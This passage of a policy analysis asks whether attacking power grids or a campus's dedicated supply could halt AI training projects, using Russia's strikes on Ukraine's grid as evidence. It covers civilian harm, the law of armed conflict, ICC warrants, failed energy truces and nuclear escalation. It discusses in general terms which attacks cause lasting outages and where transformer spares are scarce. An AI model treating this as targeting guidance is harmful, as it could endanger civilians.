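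| Wartime practice | The country would start with full stocks and rested crews | Its crews and officials would have little experience of repairing a grid under attack |

For the United States and China, distance is probably the most important difference from the war in Ukraine. Vogt and Kollars expect that most of each country's data centers will be within its own borders, where only the most aggressive strategic attacks could reach them. Russia's method depends on striking the same grid repeatedly from nearby. An attacker who couldn't do that would need a first strike that caused damage crews could not quickly repair.

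Sabotage avoids the problem of distance but has its own limits. The American Security Project reports that by 2024, Chinese hackers had kept access to American energy, water, transport and communications networks for at least five years. They could use this access to turn off equipment, but the cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid caused outages of only hours because most of the hardware remained usable. People on the ground could do more lasting damage, but they would find it much harder to return once guards were watching the site.

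Ukraine's grid could absorb unusually large losses because engineers built it for an economy that used far more electricity than Ukraine does now. A fast-growing American grid has no comparable surplus, and its largest new customers are AI campuses whose demand would not fall in a crisis. If an attack caused a regional shortage, the operator might restore power to homes and hospitals quickly but still lack the gigawatt a campus needs. Damage to only the campus's own connection would not cause such a shortage, because the rest of the grid would still have power to send.

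The United States may also find it harder than Ukraine did to get replacement equipment from abroad. Some donors had equipment that matched Ukraine's grid, but few European utilities use 345, 500 or 765 kilovolts, which are among the main American transmission voltages, so most suitable spares would have to come from within North America. For a single campus, foreign supply matters less than whether the owner bought spares beforehand.

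Lack of practice would probably slow the response to a first attack. Even Ukraine, which had planned for damage to its grid, needed months to settle on standards for its shelters. American utilities are used to hurricanes and ice storms, which mostly bring down poles and lines, but they have rarely had to replace several large transformers at once. But their crews would not face new air-raid alerts every night, which are one of the main causes of delay in Ukraine.

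## Civilian harm, law and escalation

Ukraine's blackouts have hurt civilians most. Attacking a national grid to stop an AI campus would probably do the same, because homes, hospitals and water utilities depend on the same power plants and transmission lines as a campus that runs on grid power.

### What stops when the power does

A long power cut also stops services that run on electricity, such as the pumps that carry water to the upper floors of tall buildings. Most homes in Ukrainian cities get their heat through pipes from central boiler houses or from plants that make both heat and electricity. Lapatina (2025) explains in *Russia and Ukraine Pummel Each Other’s Energy Infrastructure* that these mainly burn natural gas. A home can therefore lose heat if Russia hits the heating plant, the gas supply or the grid that powers the heating system's pumps.

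On 1 December 2026, a Russian attack cut off electricity, heating and water in parts of Kyiv. The city's water utility said grid disruptions had stopped its equipment, according to UA.News' *Kyiv is experiencing widespread power, water, and heating outages* (2026). Eleven hospitals switched to their own generators, boilers and wells, and the mayor said they were still providing full care. *Kyiv reports Russian strikes on six energy targets despite Trump’s ceasefire declaration* (2026) describes earlier outages, in October, that disrupted the city's sewage system and twice abruptly stopped subway trains.

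The winter of 2025–26 was the worst so far. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) counted at least 423 attacks on electricity facilities and 74 on heating plants and related sites between October and March (*UN report details increase in civilian deaths*, 2026). At times people had electricity for only a couple of hours a day. Hundreds of thousands lost heating, many for weeks, while temperatures fell below −20°C in Ukraine's coldest winter since 2010. OHCHR's *Attacks against Ukraine's energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026) adds that the outages closed schools, disrupted health care and drove some people from their homes. Older people and people with disabilities suffered disproportionately. One resident interviewed for Amnesty International's *Ukraine* kept warm with a brick heated on a gas flame.

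Nobody seems to have published a count of the people these outages killed. OHCHR recorded 1,272 civilians killed and 6,871 injured from December to May, but those figures cover the whole war, including drone attacks near the front. Deaths from cold are hard to attribute, because cold often kills by making an existing illness worse.

In mid-November, Russian strikes cut power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv, and President Volodymyr Zelensky put the number without power nationwide at almost 700,000 (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*). The Kyiv Independent reported that many residents had already begun to leave the capital.

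### Civilians may lose power before the campus does

A government that rations electricity can keep an AI campus running by cutting off other users. In mid-January 2026, Ukraine could supply about 11 of the 18 gigawatts it needed, or 61%. If it had also kept a one-gigawatt AI campus fully powered, everyone else would have received 10 gigawatts, or 56% of what they needed. They would have had electricity for about an hour and 20 minutes less each day, on average. People would have noticed, but a government that considered the campus vital might well have accepted the loss.

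An attacker would have had to do much more damage to force the campus off. Suppose hospitals, water utilities, the military and other protected users needed six gigawatts and the campus needed one. The government would not have had to choose between those users and the campus until supply fell below seven gigawatts, and by then unprotected homes would have had no electricity.

This calculation assumes that the grid operator controls who loses power. A sudden collapse like the one in November 2022 cuts off nearly everyone, including a campus without backup power. A government might also cut off the campus first, since disconnecting that one customer would free enough power for hundreds of thousands of homes. But the attacker would not control that choice, and a government would be less likely to make it the more determined it was to finish its AI project.

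Damage to equipment that serves only the campus would spare most civilians. Some could still be harmed, because a substation or gas pipeline that appears to supply only the campus may have other customers. Hospitals and banks may also rely on the campus's computing. Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers, for example, disrupted banks and payment companies. This harm would probably still be far smaller than that from a winter-long national power shortage.

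### When the law allows an attack on electricity

The law of armed conflict allows some attacks on electricity infrastructure but does not treat a whole grid as a target. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A substation that powers an arms factory could meet both conditions even if it also powers homes.

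The proportionality rule still prohibits an attack on such a substation if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers disagree about how much indirect harm a commander must count, such as a patient's death after a hospital generator runs out of fuel. But when a grid has already failed several times in winter, a commander would have difficulty arguing that such harm was unforeseeable.

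Commanders must also check what the target is, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. If a campus were itself a military objective, this rule would favor attacking equipment that serves only the campus over attacking the regional grid.

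The law requires a military justification for each target. Russia says its attacks on civilian energy sites are justified because they degrade Ukraine's military capability, and it denies targeting civilians themselves, Reuters reports. The military argument has some merit, because weapons factories and electric railways use power from the grid. But Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, concluded that the scale of the attacks suggested an attempt to disable the whole network, and that treating all of Ukraine's energy infrastructure as a military objective is unlawful, according to The African Mirror. Amnesty International (2022) had already argued that civilian morale is not a lawful target.

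Ukraine's rationing also weakens Russia's case for the strikes. The government guarantees electricity to military units and the defense industry, so a general shortage mostly affects households first. The strikes therefore bring less military advantage than the army's dependence on the grid suggests, and do more harm to civilians. A state that attacked a national grid to stop an AI campus would have the same problem if the campus's power supply was protected in this way.

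HRMMU, the UN's monitoring mission in Ukraine, found reasonable grounds to believe that multiple aspects of Russia's 2024 campaign had violated the law. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) concluded that the 2025–26 attacks on energy also appeared to have violated it. Neither finding is a court judgment. The same rules bind Ukraine, which has attacked electricity and heating facilities in Russia's Belgorod region. OHCHR (2026) reported that at least 12 Ukrainian attacks caused power outages in occupied Crimea in June 2026.

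### The International Criminal Court's warrants

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over the first winter's strikes. On 5 March 2024 it named Sergei Kobylash, commander of Russia's long-range aviation, and Viktor Sokolov, commander of the Black Sea Fleet, according to PISM's *ICC Issues Arrest Warrant for Gens. Shoigu and Gerasimov*. On 24 June it added Sergei Shoigu, defense minister during the strikes, and Valery Gerasimov, chief of the general staff, according to the ICC's *Situation in Ukraine* (2024).

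All four are accused of two war crimes, directing attacks at civilian objects and causing excessive incidental harm to civilians, and of "inhumane acts" as a crime against humanity. The warrants cover missile strikes on power plants and substations from at least 10 October 2022 to at least 9 March 2023, according to JURIST's *ICC issues arrest warrants for top Russia defense officials* (2024).

Even for sites that might have been military targets, the judges found that the expected civilian harm would have been "clearly excessive" compared with the anticipated military advantage, The Courier (2024) reported. That test is harder to meet than the ordinary proportionality rule, which prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, even if not clearly so. But a warrant requires only reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed a crime, much less proof than a conviction requires.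 The court sealed the details to protect witnesses, so outsiders can't check which strikes the judges considered.

As of late 2026, no country appears to have arrested any of the four. The ICC has no police force and relies on its member states to make arrests, and Russia is not a member. The court doesn't hold trials without the accused present. Russia's Security Council, whose secretary by then was Shoigu himself, called the June warrants part of a hybrid war against Russia, according to Polskie Radio. The warrants may restrict where the men can travel, but they have not stopped the campaign, which has grown greatly since 2024.

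### Enforcing an AI agreement in peacetime

If a state broke an agreement limiting AI training, another state would need a legal right to use force before it could lawfully attack a campus to enforce the agreement. The UN Charter generally allows force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Training a prohibited model is not in itself an armed attack, and the United States and China could each veto an authorization to use force against it.

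Some states claim a right to act against an imminent attack, but striking a training run that might produce a dangerous system months later would require a much broader version of that claim. Supporters of a strike could argue that superintelligence would be so dangerous that it would be too late to act once an attack was imminent. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building a bomb, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Governments could consent to enforcement in an AI agreement, which would give an attacker a better legal case, but the target state might withdraw its consent before the strike.

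A missile strike on a substation is a use of force, just as bombing the data center itself would be. A cyberattack that briefly turned off the power might not count as a use of force, depending on its effects, but it could still violate the other state's sovereignty. International law lets a state respond to a treaty violation with limited countermeasures, such as suspending some of its own obligations, but these generally cannot involve force.

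The rules on choosing targets would not change, because on the usual view the law of armed conflict applies from the first strike between two states, even if neither has declared war. Breaking an AI agreement would not by itself make a commercial campus a military objective, though a campus that trained systems for the armed forces would be much easier to classify as one. The United States defines military objectives more broadly than many other states do, and accepts some attacks on economic assets that sustain a war effort. That view would do less to justify a strike in peacetime, when there is no war effort to sustain.

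### Coercing a government and stopping a machine

The historical record suggests that bombing is unlikely to force a government to give in by making its people suffer. Khakova and her co-authors, writing for the Modern War Institute, cite the political scientist Robert Pape, who argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that strategic air campaigns rarely coerce populations into political surrender. Pape distinguishes punishment, which makes civilians suffer, from denial, which prevents the enemy from achieving its military aims. He argues that denial works more often because governments and populations will endure a great deal for aims they consider important, and bombing tends to turn people against the attacker.

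Ukraine's experience supports this view. Russia has attacked the grid in every winter of the full-scale war, yet in December 2026 Zelensky was still refusing to capitulate, according to dpa-AFX's *Klitschko* (2026). The strikes have given Russia some bargaining power, since Ukraine has repeatedly offered to stop attacking Russian energy sites if Russia stops attacking the grid, but that is a much smaller concession than the ones Russia wants.

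Kosovo is the most obvious counterexample, but it is hard to say how much the blackouts contributed to Serbia's decision to accept NATO's terms. NATO bombed Serbia's electricity system in May 1999, and Serbia's government accepted the terms in June. Serbia was also losing Russian support and faced a possible ground invasion.

Ukraine may also be unusually hard to coerce, because Russia is demanding its territory and threatening its independence. A demand to pause one AI project would usually be easier to accept. But MAIM assumes that states will see superintelligence as decisive for their survival, and a government that believed this might resist as stubbornly as Ukraine has.

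Pape's argument is strong evidence against causing a national blackout to pressure a government, but weak evidence against cutting the power to a single campus. Computers without electricity stop whether or not the government gives in, so an attack on the campus's own supply is closer to what Pape calls denial than to punishment. An attack on the national grid relies much more on punishment if the government keeps the campus running while homes go dark.

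### Energy truces

A state that wanted to limit a conflict over AI might promise not to attack the national grid. The attempts at energy truces in Ukraine suggest that such promises are easily broken. In March 2025 the United States brokered a limited energy truce, which Lapatina says Russia did not observe. Russia accused Ukraine of violating it.

At the end of January 2026, US President Donald Trump said Vladimir Putin had agreed not to fire on Kyiv and other towns for a week. Russia launched 111 drones and one ballistic missile the following night, far fewer than in its most intense attacks, according to Rigzone's *Zelenskiy Invites Russia to Energy Strikes Truce*. The Kremlin had not yet confirmed an agreement. Attacks on energy continued in February, according to HRMMU's *Energy attacks amid an unusually harsh winter* (2026), so any pause was short.

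Trump announced two more energy ceasefires that autumn. Putin rejected the 14 September ceasefire, according to Mint's *Russia-Ukraine war*. On 11 October Trump said both sides had agreed to stop immediately. This surprised Zelensky, who said Ukraine would accept if Russia did. Russia had not confirmed the agreement, and it hit at least six energy targets over the next day or so. On 14 October it carried out one of the year's major attacks on the power system. The Institute for the Study of War concluded that the Kremlin had rejected the truce to keep up pressure before winter, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* (2026).

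Later proposals also failed. Zelensky said in mid-November that Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had left the decision to Putin, who did not support a temporary ceasefire, according to Report's *Zelenskyy* (2026). On 19 November a European-led coalition asked Russia for a winter-long truce, as UNN's *Russia was offered an energy truce for the entire winter* (2026) reported. A week later the Kremlin's spokesman rejected the idea and said Russia "owes nothing to anyone", according to UA.News' *Peskov rejected the idea of an energy truce between Ukraine and Russia*.

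Russia and Ukraine also have different things to protect. The Ukrainian magazine Focus points out that Russia has dozens of oil refineries, while Ukraine has one, which isn't working. A mutual halt to strikes on refineries would therefore protect Russia's refineries but leave Ukraine's substations exposed. Zelensky wanted a clear list of sites that neither side could attack. A similar dispute could arise between two AI powers if one ran its data centers on a national grid and the other had moved its data centers to dedicated gas plants.

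Limits on targets can last under better conditions. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992. The agreement appears to have held through several crises. It covers few sites, it benefits both countries, and they signed it in peacetime. The Ukrainian truces had few of these advantages, so they are better evidence about limits negotiated during a war than about limits agreed in advance.

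### Would a nuclear-armed state see a grid attack as more limited?

Some arguments for cutting the power assume that the other side would see a reversible attack as restrained. States have responded to cyberattacks on electricity without going to war, which partly supports this assumption. Delaney's ranking supports it only for covert damage, because he places missile strikes on the grid alongside missile strikes on data centers.

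Strikes on energy sites do not automatically lead to nuclear war, even when the country attacked has many nuclear weapons. Ukraine has hit energy sites as far as 1,200 miles inside Russia, Lapatina reports, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia had little reason to think the strikes were preparation for destroying Russia's nuclear arsenal. China and the United States could not be as sure of this if one attacked the other.

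The opposing view is that a grid attack would look like the start of a much larger war. Military bases, communications and air defense all use electricity. Important sites have backup power, but leaders could not immediately tell how far the attack would go. Some nuclear powers' published policies make this worry credible. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on civilian infrastructure among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine allows nuclear use in response to an attack on critical state or military infrastructure if losing it would disrupt the response of its nuclear forces. China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, but an adversary might not rely on that promise in a crisis.

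A strike on a data center would have a clearer purpose than a strike on a power grid and affect fewer people, but it could kill staff and destroy equipment worth tens of billions of dollars. Iran's attacks on Amazon's sites in the Gulf did not lead to the use of nuclear weapons, but they are poor evidence of how the United States would react to a strike on its own soil, because the sites were abroad and the two countries were already at war.

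An attack on a nuclear-armed state's national grid would probably seem less limited than a strike on one data center. An attack on equipment that supplies power only to the data center would probably seem more limited than a strike on the building, if the state's government could tell that nothing else was under attack. Confirming that might take hours, and a government expecting more missiles might act before then.
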